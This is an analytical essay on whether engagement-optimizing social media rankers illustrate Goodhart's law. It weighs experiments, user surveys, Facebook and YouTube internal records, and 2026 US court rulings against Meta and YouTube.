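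If participants did a third of their scrolling on a desktop, and effects grow in proportion to exposure, then altering their phone feeds as well would triple both the reduction in polarization, to about 0.08 SD, and the drop in reported experience, to about 0.11 SD. Nobody has tested whether effects do grow in proportion to exposure. Someone who reads a more constructive feed in the morning may respond less strongly to more of it at night.

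Stray and colleagues cite experiments that indirectly support the effect on friends' feeds. In these experiments, less polarized people liked and shared less polarizing content. The Challenge couldn't measure that effect on feeds because it is system-wide, and the Challenge changed the feeds of scattered individuals.

The response of creators is the least certain of the three, and it could reduce the rankers' benefits. Creators adapt to what algorithms reward, but they have not yet had a reason to adapt to these rankers, because no creator's audience depended on them. The Challenge therefore tested the score for compassion and curiosity, which is also a proxy, when it was presumably at its most accurate. Once the score determined who got attention, some people would learn to write misleading or contemptuous posts in a compassionate and curious tone, much as YouTube's uploaders learned to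 make thumbnails that attracted clicks. Even so, the rankers might do more good at full scale than in the experiment.

It is also unclear how long the benefit would last. The announcement calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". At six months, the experiment was longer than any comparable one, and Stray and colleagues say that users generally take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, which suggests that the novelty had worn off. But the last survey took place while the rankers were still running, so it can't show whether the change in people's feelings would outlast the feed that produced it. The published results also don't show the change growing from month to month.

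Some of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender system for Bluesky and other apps that use the same protocol. A ranker that runs inside an app could reach people's phones, which would remove the first limitation. That would not be enough to test how creators respond, because they have little reason to change their style for a feed that only a small part of their audience has chosen to use.

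## Surveys: do engagement rankings show people what they say they want?

Asking people about the posts in their feeds is a more direct test of Goodhart's law than measuring polarization. If an engagement ranker picks posts that people say they want less than the alternatives, then optimizing the proxy, engagement, has moved the feed away from at least a rough measure of its value to the user, whether or not anybody's politics change.

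### Twenty tweets from two feeds

Milli and colleagues ran such a test on Twitter between 11 and 27 February 2023. They recruited 806 American users through a website for paid online tasks and had them install a browser extension. The extension copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for each person and covered the screen so the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds.

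Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, which took about half an hour and earned them $10. For each tweet, they judged how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author was, and how much of each emotion they felt themselves. They also marked whether it concerned a political or social issue. If it did, they said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility toward the side opposite the author's, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. To measure stated preference, Milli and colleagues asked whether participants wanted to be shown tweets like it when they used Twitter, with no, indifferent and yes as the possible answers. Participants could take part up to four times, and the 806 users supplied 1,730 usable sets of ratings.

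| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 SD |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
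| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

All of these differences remain statistically significant after a correction for the 26 outcomes tested. The researchers had expected readers of the algorithm's tweets to feel happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankers keep people coming back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

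Engagement and stated preference only partly diverge. The algorithm gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted across all tweets, but less among political tweets. Since the overall result was positive, the algorithm's nonpolitical tweets presumably did somewhat better than the chronological ones. If ratings followed a bell curve, the overall gain of 0.06 SD would move a median tweet to about the 52nd percentile, and the political loss of 0.18 SD would move it to about the 43rd. In the linear model of quality and provocation, *bc* would be just below 1 for tweets in general and above 1 for political tweets.

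The overall gain looks small beside the gain in use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with participants from seven large platforms and several research institutions. It cites a paper on the users whom Twitter had kept on chronological feeds since 2016. They saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users, so ranking went with about 60% more viewing. The two scales aren't comparable, and people might read much more of a feed that is only slightly better. But the extra viewing is probably a very poor measure of how much better people liked the tweets.

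The −0.18 SD figure compares political tweets in one feed with political tweets in the other, so it doesn't mean that people want less politics in general. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the figure, but they describe it as a difference between political tweets and other tweets.

The low political ratings have at least two possible explanations other than engagement being a poor proxy. The algorithm adds tweets from strangers, and people may care less for strangers' politics. The ranker may also have predicted engagement badly. Milli and colleagues asked participants what they wanted but didn't record whether they liked, replied to or lingered on the same tweets. If Ana neither wants the mocking post nor reacts to it, the ranker has failed at its objective of predicting engagement, so her not wanting the post isn't evidence that engagement is a poor proxy.

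The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users overall. About 53% were under 35, compared with 33% in a 2020 national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%.

### Values, likes and replies on X

In a later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) analysed data from September and October 2024 on the 715 X users mentioned in Stanford HAI's article. They avoided the complication of strangers' posts by looking only at posts from accounts that people followed, and estimated which of these the algorithm was more likely to promote. A language model labelled each post for 19 basic values from a standard psychological theory, such as caring, tradition and societal security. The participants had stated how much they held each value.

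The researchers then compared how strongly each person held different values with how often those values appeared in posts. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings matched, and −1 would mean that one was the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.302 for everything posted by the accounts people followed, and −0.150 for the posts the algorithm promoted from among these, with a confidence interval from −0.169 to −0.132. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended slightly to promote posts expressing the values they held less strongly.

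The result is much firmer for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In Epstein and colleagues' own replication, the figures were −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans, so the Republican result is best treated as about zero. Participants didn't notice much misalignment. When asked which values they thought the algorithm promoted, both groups gave answers that correlated slightly positively with their own values.

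This measures the target less directly than Milli's question does. Someone can care about nature but not want to read about it on X, and a post can appeal to a value someone holds while making an argument they find stupid. Still, this study and Milli's used different measures in different years, and both found that the ranker departed modestly from something users had said.

Epstein and colleagues also observed how people engaged with the posts. Likes and reposts agreed fairly well with people's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). The proposed explanation is that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and X's algorithm, which gives predicted replies heavy weight, then shows them more posts like those.

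That fits the mocking post in Ana's feed, which ranked first because of its reply weight. But the evidence is thin, because the analysis rests on 961 labelled engagements by 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of those, as they did of engagement generally, there were only about 65. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. If it holds up, the problem is more the weights than engagement itself, since a ranker that counted only likes and reposts would use signals that match what people say they value.

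### One user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use an analogy to explain why people might keep using a feed whose contents they don't much want. A party guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, and a kind host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. But the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take it away. The company in their model is like this host. It wants its users to be happy, and its only mistake is assuming that people want whatever they consume.

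The model gives each user two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the post on the screen, and a reflective self decides whether to open the app and, when it gets the chance, whether to leave. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she could be doing instead.
- *q* is the probability, after each post, that she is still interested.
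- *p* is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self, who goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average. After that she gets nothing from the feed, but she can't leave until a post fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) posts. Each of these costs her *W*. This gives

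posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that for Ana *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so she wants to read ten posts and gains 0.5 from each. The platform then makes a change to its ranking that raises only *p*.

| p | Posts Ana wanted | Extra posts | Total | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
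| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

As Ana's count rises from 10 posts to 14, a company that counts posts sees every change as an improvement, but each one leaves her a little worse off. At p = 0.9, a visit would leave her 4 points worse off, so her reflective self doesn't open the app at all, and the company sees one of its heaviest users quit without warning.

The company also can't tell from the number of posts Ana reads which change it has made. If better material had kept her interested for 13 posts (a *q* of about 0.92) without appealing to her impulsive self, she would have gained 6.5. With a *p* of 0.75, she also reads 13 posts but gains only 2.

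Gripping posts can be good for Ana, because a post that hooks her impulsive self is often more fun for her reflective self too. If *v* rises with *p*, say as 1.5 + 0.5p, value and engagement increase together until *p* is about 0.55, where she reads 11.2 posts and gains about 6.5. Past that point, her sessions keep getting longer but the value falls, reaching zero at about 19.5 posts. The curve has the same general shape as the one Gao and colleagues found for language models, although their curve was caused by error in a reward model and this one by Ana's trouble stopping.

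Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If Ana needs 20 dull videos worth 1.2 each to learn what she came for, she gains 4 after subtracting 1 per video for her time. Ten better videos worth 1.5 each would have given her 5 in half the time.

The model shows that a company with good intentions and perfect records of behaviour could still make its users worse off. It can't show how often this happens, because *p*, *q* and *v* aren't observable. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. That seems reasonable for somebody scrolling at two in the morning, but it is less obviously right for a person who intends to read only serious news and enjoys her evening more when she doesn't.

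### Automatic behaviour on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, looked for signs of impulsive choices in what algorithms learn. Psychologists have found that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. An algorithm trained on snap decisions should therefore learn more prejudice than one trained on considered decisions, even if the same people made both.

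Facebook allows a rough comparison, because people react to friends' posts in the News Feed fairly automatically but choose more deliberately whom to add from "People You May Know", the list of suggested friends. Agan and colleagues found that the News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by Black friends, or Muslim users posts by Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in the suggested friends.

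A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute reports a mixed result like Milli's. The News Feed tended to rank posts higher the more people said they wanted to see them, so it followed stated preferences to some extent. But among posts that people wanted equally, it ranked those from their own racial group higher. This is good evidence that the ranking reflected something users hadn't asked for, but weaker evidence that automatic behaviour was the cause, since the two algorithms differ in many other ways, including what they have to predict.

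### Toxic posts, clicks and welfare

Milli and colleagues measured what people wanted but not what they did. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues measured both for toxic content. One of them describes the study in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them for six weeks. The threshold was low, since the extension hid anything that at least two people in ten would be expected to call rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

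People who saw less toxic content used the platforms less. An index of engagement across the three sites fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%. They also saw and clicked on fewer advertisements on Facebook. They spent some of the time on other sites instead, such as Reddit. The mix of topics hardly changed, so the drop in use doesn't seem to come from hiding politics or sport along with the toxic content. The users' own posts also became less toxic.

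The 0.054 SD estimate is less certain than it sounds. Simply comparing two halves of a 742-person sample gives a margin of error of about 0.14 SD either way, so the researchers presumably relied on records of how active each person had been beforehand. The estimate helps explain why Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X when they moved hostile posts down, because an experiment of that size would probably have missed an effect this small.

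A fall in use could mean that people missed the toxic posts. To find out, the team ran a second experiment in which 4,120 people saw posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic ones were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The team then asked how much money people would want to do another task that involved reading similar posts. Someone who dislikes the posts should ask for more.

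Only some of the toxic posts made people worse off by this measure. For those posts, the experiment shows that the same content can draw more clicks and leave people worse off, which Milli's experiment does not show. It doesn't support the stronger claim that toxic posts in general are a trap. Clicking on a comment section out of curiosity is also very different from spending an evening there.

### Whether stated preference is just another proxy

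An economist might object to this survey evidence because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately and may say what sounds respectable. On this view, Ana tells a researcher that she wants fewer furious tweets to make a good impression, and her behaviour is a better guide to what she wants.

The objection does weaken the evidence from some surveys. Milli and colleagues cite Rathje and colleagues' *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (2024), which found that American adults believed that platforms amplify negative and hostile content and thought that they shouldn't. Someone who thought platforms should amplify it might be reluctant to say so. A question about what is good for everyone also tells us little about what the respondent likes to read.

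The objection that embarrassment skews people's answers has less force against ratings of particular tweets. If embarrassment had driven those ratings, participants should have turned down hostile tweets of every kind. But when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by participants' own answers, the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed roughly the same, while hostility toward the participant's own side declined. People were evidently willing to tell a researcher that they wanted to see their opponents insulted, though some of them may not have found this embarrassing.

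Fatigue can't easily explain why the algorithm's political tweets did worse. Rating twenty or so tweets on a dozen questions is tedious, and the researchers excluded about 15% of completed surveys for failing attention checks. But the tweets from the two feeds came in random order, so careless answers would have affected both feeds equally and blurred the differences between them.

The wording of the question matters more, because "tweets like" this one could refer to the author, the subject or the tone. A person might be glad to have read one tweet about an earthquake and not want any more. Participants in Cunningham's workshop had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry, or between asking whether you like it and whether it is good for the world. They also said that almost everybody gives a 4 or 5 on five-point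 scales, since "worth your time" is a low bar. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a decision it already wanted to make. Because the answers depend so much on the wording, they can't simply be treated as what people want.

The economist is right that stated preference is also a proxy, but that doesn't make engagement an accurate one. When the two proxies disagree about the same political tweets, at least one must be inaccurate, and we need a third measure to tell which. The toxicity experiment provides one in the amount of money people asked for, which agreed with the survey answers for some posts.

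### Ranking by what people say

A platform could respond by ranking posts by stated preference, which Milli and colleagues simulated. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, then kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. The resulting selection was less partisan than Twitter's own and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

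Most of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Readers would have seen fewer of their opponents' views and fewer attacks on themselves, but would still have seen their own side's attacks. The new selection didn't differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made people feel about either side. This may be an improvement if the target is value to the user, but it is hard to call it one if the target is a healthy public debate. The conflict was reversed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where rankers slightly reduced polarization but slightly worsened people's reported experience.

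Agan and colleagues had suggested that people favour their own group mostly through automatic behaviour, and on Facebook, ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism toward one's own racial or religious group. Politics seems to work differently. Many people will, on reflection, defend wanting fewer posts from the other party, though most wouldn't endorse wanting fewer posts from friends of another race.

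The conflict may be easier to avoid than the simulation suggests. A three-point scale produces many ties. If Ana says yes to six of twenty tweets, no to five and is indifferent to nine, the platform can choose which four of those nine complete a selection of ten. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the selection became much less hostile and no longer favoured the reader's own side, while matching stated preferences just as well. The pool was also only twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. It may have included few civil tweets from the other side, and readers might have said yes to more of them if they had been shown more.

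Real platforms would face a different difficulty, because they ask people about only a small fraction of posts and train a model to predict the answers for the rest. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham's workshop already did this. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers.

Even such a weak prediction may be useful. If scores follow bell curves, showing the top tenth of posts ranked by it would raise stated preference by about 0.35 SD over a random choice. By the same calculation, Twitter's engagement score would need a correlation of only about 0.03 with stated preference to produce the 0.06 SD that Milli and colleagues found. The comparison is biased in favor of the survey model, because the Twitter figure is measured against a chronological feed from accounts that people chose, which is already better than a random one.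 Even so, ranking by a weak prediction of stated preference can give people more of what they say they want than ranking by an accurate prediction of engagement.

If a platform ranked posts by predicted survey answers, creators would have a reason to exploit the prediction's errors, as with any other proxy. But survey answers are harder for a determined group to rig than clicks and replies, because a platform can survey a random sample of users, while a small minority produces most of the clicks and replies.

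### Better measures of value

Later regret is closer to the target than an answer given on the spot. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform and subtracting that from the time they actually spend. In the table above, Ana wanted ten posts and read 13, so the company could infer that *p* is about 0.75. A survey after each session could also show whether longer sessions are better. If reported value rises with session length and then falls, the posts are probably both good and hard to stop reading.

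However, minimizing regret is a poor objective, because people who never open the app have none. In the version of the model where gripping posts are also more enjoyable, Ana does best when she reads about 1.2 posts more than she meant to, and a company that eliminated those extra posts would reduce her gain from 6.5 to 5.

Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back over months or years, is the measure companies tend to trust. Several platforms told the workshop that users they had kept on a mostly chronological feed for long periods were substantially less likely to stay than users with ranked feeds. This is the best evidence against a strong reading of Goodhart's law for feeds, since people who got nothing from ranking would presumably leave. The rankers in these comparisons also used quality scores and other terms, so the higher retention can't be attributed to predicted engagement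 alone.

But people also go back to things they would like to give up, and to places where their friends are. In the two-selves model, Ana returns whether a visit is worth 5 to her or 1, so her return shows only that the value is above zero. Across millions of people with different alternatives, some would leave as the value fell, so retention does provide information about value, though slowly.

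Retention can also conflict with people's values. Workshop participants said that engagement requiring effort, such as writing a long comment, tends to be a better sign that someone will stay than a quick like. But Epstein and colleagues found that replies were the form of engagement least in line with people's values. Ana's habit of telling strangers off may bring her back, even though she may not want the posts that provoke her.

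Researchers could instead let people choose between feeds, but hardly anybody changes a setting. Cunningham and colleagues quote a Meta document about an option to hide like counts on posts. When people had to turn it on, 0.72% did, and when it was already on, 35% left it on. They also cite research finding that somewhere between 1% and 10% of users opt out of Twitter's algorithm, but because defaults are so powerful, this low rate is weak evidence of what people prefer. A fairer test would have everyone try both feeds for a few weeks and then choose, with neither as the default.

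Surveys of people's satisfaction with a platform, or with their lives, come closer to measuring what matters than ratings of single posts do, but they are nearly useless for choosing between rankers. Most ranking changes affect satisfaction with the platform too little for even a large company to detect, and they typically change broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Ratings of single posts respond readily to ranking changes.

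An experiment could combine several of these measures by assigning some people to an engagement ranker and others to one trained on survey answers. It would ask them a day later which posts they would rather have missed, and count how many still used the platform a year later. If the survey ranker led to less regret but lower retention, the company would have to choose between its users' stated preferences and its own interest in keeping them. If it led to less regret and higher retention, engagement would be a poor proxy even for the company's own purposes. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the point.

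## Company records: what platforms found when they changed the objective

Platforms have changed their rankers' objectives for all users at once, an experiment that outside researchers can't run. Their internal records contain the weights the rankers used, the reasons staff gave for them, and tests on far more people than any academic study could recruit. Some records also describe how publishers and politicians responded to the changes, which experiments on scattered individuals miss.

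The public has seen only a small and uneven part of these records. Most of the Facebook documents come from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who copied them before leaving in 2021 and became a prominent critic of the company. Gizmodo, which published some of the documents on ranking, describes them as "unfiltered, if fragmented". Many are messages between employees whose job was to look for harm. In one exchange reproduced by Canal Meio, an employee said he was collecting evidence that politicians had "weaponized" the angry reaction, and he and his colleagues added that there wasn't much yet. Press reports usually give the conclusions of internal tests without sample sizes or confidence intervals.

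### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour posts that got friends and family to interact. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people than interaction, and said he expected users to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

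Facebook called its new proxy "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

According to a report on the website of the TV station KEYT, the company had asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. MSI therefore began with some basis in what people said they valued, though the survey supported the multipliers for friends better than it supported weighting a comment thirty times as much as a like.

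BuzzFeed's 2018 post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth 480,000 likes before any multipliers. The algorithm gave a comment the same points whether the commenter was enjoying a conversation or telling a stranger off. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest in the algorithm, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously and cited it in a memo.

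In tests in August 2018, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, while time on the site declined as predicted. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down. This is close to the test needed for Goodhart's law, because the company had moved the proxy in the direction it wanted and then asked people about the target. The evidence is weaker without the survey numbers, because "many" could mean 20% or 60%, and some people dislike any redesign.

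The change had benefits too. One memo reported that content from close connections was more trustworthy, and that users found it more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the effects of the extra reward for comments and reshares outweighed these benefits. If so, the part of MSI with the strongest survey support worked fairly well, and the harm came from the part with less support.

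Staff later focused on a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank when Facebook predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. To use invented figures, suppose Ana has a 1% chance of resharing a post, and her reshare would lead to 20 comments worth 30 points each. The post then gains 6 expected points, as much as six certain likes, even if Ana would get nothing from it. This ranker predicted further ahead than one that scores only Ana's own reaction, but it still predicted what people would do with the post, not how the post would change them.

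### Publishers and parties adapt

Facebook's researchers also recorded how political parties responded to the algorithm change. In an internal report from April 2019, they wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

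This is the most direct evidence so far of the system-wide effect that the Meta election experiments couldn't measure. But it consists of parties' statements about themselves, and a party accused of nastiness has an obvious reason to blame Facebook. The Polish figure is one team's estimate.

Other evidence on timing is less persuasive. Hagey and Horwitz cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months. That period began before the ranking change, with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could easily explain the rise. Nieman Lab (2021) notes that a 2017 report had already found highly political publishers to be especially good at provoking anger, so Facebook's change may have increased an existing reward for anger.

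### Five points for anger, then none

The best-documented correction was to the weights on emoji reactions. The Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reconstructed how they changed. The table combines that account with Hagey and Horwitz's.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Each emoji reaction, including "angry", counts as five likes |
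| 2018 | Each reaction counts as four likes |
| April 2019 | Facebook introduces a demotion for posts with disproportionately many angry reactions, to an unknown extent |
| Late 2019 | Managers decline to give different reactions different weights worldwide |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook reduces the role of downstream MSI for civic and health posts |
| 2020 | Each reaction counts as one and a half likes |
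| September 2020 | "Angry" counts for nothing, while "love" and "sad" count as two likes |
| After 6 January 2021 | Live video counts for at most 60 times the basic weight, down from as much as 600 |

An employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. The company took at least nine more months to remove the weight on angry reactions, partly because staff were reluctant to treat some emotions as worse than others. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments might need it.

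After Facebook set the weight to zero, data scientists found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity was unaffected. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. They don't report the size of any of these effects or an interval for the activity result, so readers can't tell how large a change in activity might have gone undetected. Facebook also adjusted other signals around the same time.

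The absence of a trade-off is less surprising given how rarely people used the angry reaction. They clicked it 429 million times a week, against 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five points each, angry clicks would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three sources, and counting comments would reduce the share further. Angry reactions happened to be concentrated on bad posts but were a tiny part of the proxy, so Facebook could discard them with little effect on its overall measure of engagement.

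Early tests showed that reducing the role of downstream MSI for civic and health information helped limit false content. In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company had noticed the side effect and had a partial remedy, but hesitated because the remedy might lower MSI, the proxy. That looks more like a conflict of interest than a failure to understand the objective.

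The records also bear on the theory of heavy tails. In 2019, a Facebook data scientist found that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, which would push most posts well down the feed. Half of a billion is still more than a million times the average, so the penalty failed on the highest-scoring posts. A high score isn't necessarily an error, so this doesn't establish that the gap between engagement and value has a heavy tail, but it does make the simple model's bell curves look optimistic.

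Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Wall Street Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another representative, Dani Lever, said the meaningful social interactions (MSI) change was meant to improve people's experience by favouring conversations between family and friends. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the engineering of the feed, came close to restating Goodhart's law when he said of the algorithm, "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited". He suggested that the company could manage the problem, saying that it had a dedicated team to find and limit the damage.

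### YouTube's changes of objective

YouTube made a simpler correction in 2012, when it switched its objective from clicks to watch time to counter clickbait. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in a 2021 company post that views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted this drop in its old proxy because it believed watch time was closer to what viewers valued.

Watch time is also a flawed measure, because it counts an hour that somebody regrets as much as an hour they enjoyed. YouTube later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time on videos with four or five stars as "valued". Most viewers never give ratings, so YouTube trained a model to predict them. Participants in Cunningham's workshop said that nearly everyone gives a four or five on such scales, so this threshold may exclude little. YouTube still needed other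 guardrails besides surveys, and in 2019 it began separately reducing recommendations of borderline videos.

In his post, Goodrow describes his own company's decisions favorably and doesn't report how much more satisfied viewers became. The fall in views is good evidence that YouTube changed the objective substantially, but it is harder to say whether viewers were better off afterwards.

### Evidence for the law, or for the ease of correcting it

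In each case the company chose a proxy, noticed a side effect and changed the proxy. Critics emphasize the original choice and its side effect, while defenders emphasize that the company responded. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* makes the defenders' case against the Washington Post's framing, describing engineers who had to pick a weight for a new signal before they knew how people would use it.

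The side effects are good evidence for Goodhart's law, and they fit several of Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Publishers who turned to outrage because it earned comments are an adversarial case. So are people who commented only "yes" or a full stop, since each such comment counted as 15 likes until 2020 and raised the measure without any conversation taking place. The angry reaction is a more doubtful example, because the published documents contain no evidence that it was once a good sign of value and then deteriorated. It may have been a bad proxy from the start, particularly since Zuckerberg had publicly encouraged people to use it to show dislike.

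The easiest part of these corrections was changing a weight, which takes very little engineering. Facebook could also reverse a mistaken change to a weight, whereas nobody can reverse a change in a country's political habits that way. Finding out which weight to change was harder and required surveys, human judgements of content, and staff who were free to look for problems. Agreeing to the change took longest, especially when engagement might fall.

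Company records are also subject to a selection effect, because they contain only the side effects that somebody noticed, mostly ones that were easy to measure, such as misleading thumbnails and false news. If a ranker had slowly made people lonelier or more hostile over ten years, a test lasting a few weeks would not have detected it, and no memo would describe the correction. The successful corrections therefore show that companies can fix some proxy failures, but not what fraction they find.

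Each change also left the platform optimizing another proxy. Facebook had introduced MSI itself as a correction, partly because time spent on video seemed bad for people. A replacement can be better than the old proxy and still have errors that creators will discover.

### What US courts have decided

Since 2023, US states and individual users have argued in court that engagement-driven design harms children. The cases have produced two jury verdicts, one judge's ruling and one very large settlement, and these outcomes differ a good deal in what they establish.

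In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users adequately. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine. The jury, which was not unanimous, awarded $6 million and assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies had said they would appeal. Meta maintains that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google says the case misrepresents YouTube, which it calls a streaming platform.

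The trial provides limited evidence about feed rankers for two reasons. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, Kaley's lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not the sole or main cause. The judge also told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos she saw, because Section 230 of a 1996 law shields platforms from liability for what users publish. The case therefore concerned endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. It didn't test whether the ranker chose worse posts than another ranker would have, which is the second link in the chain from engagement to social damage.

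New Mexico's case against Meta addressed the objective more directly. In March, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young users, as Hay, Knauth and Jones (2026) report in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three weeks of testimony without a jury and ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers things like polluted waterways. His reason, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026), was that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers' health and safety.

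Biedscheid found that Meta pursued a proxy to the detriment of its users, and his finding is the legal statement closest to the Goodhart argument. Meta has said it will appeal. The ruling also covers sexual exploitation by adults who found children through the platforms, so the $567 million is not an estimate of the harm from engagement ranking alone. Biedscheid did not change the ranking, and Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he could not order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay.

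The largest case was settled without a finding. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta and a coalition of state attorneys general announced a settlement of up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta denied the allegations. In their *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), the parties asked the court to resolve claims that the states had "alleged", and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the agreement as subject to court approval. The sum does not prove harm, though people will probably cite it as proof. A company can settle because it expects to lose, because a trial is embarrassing, or because fighting 51 attorneys general is expensive.

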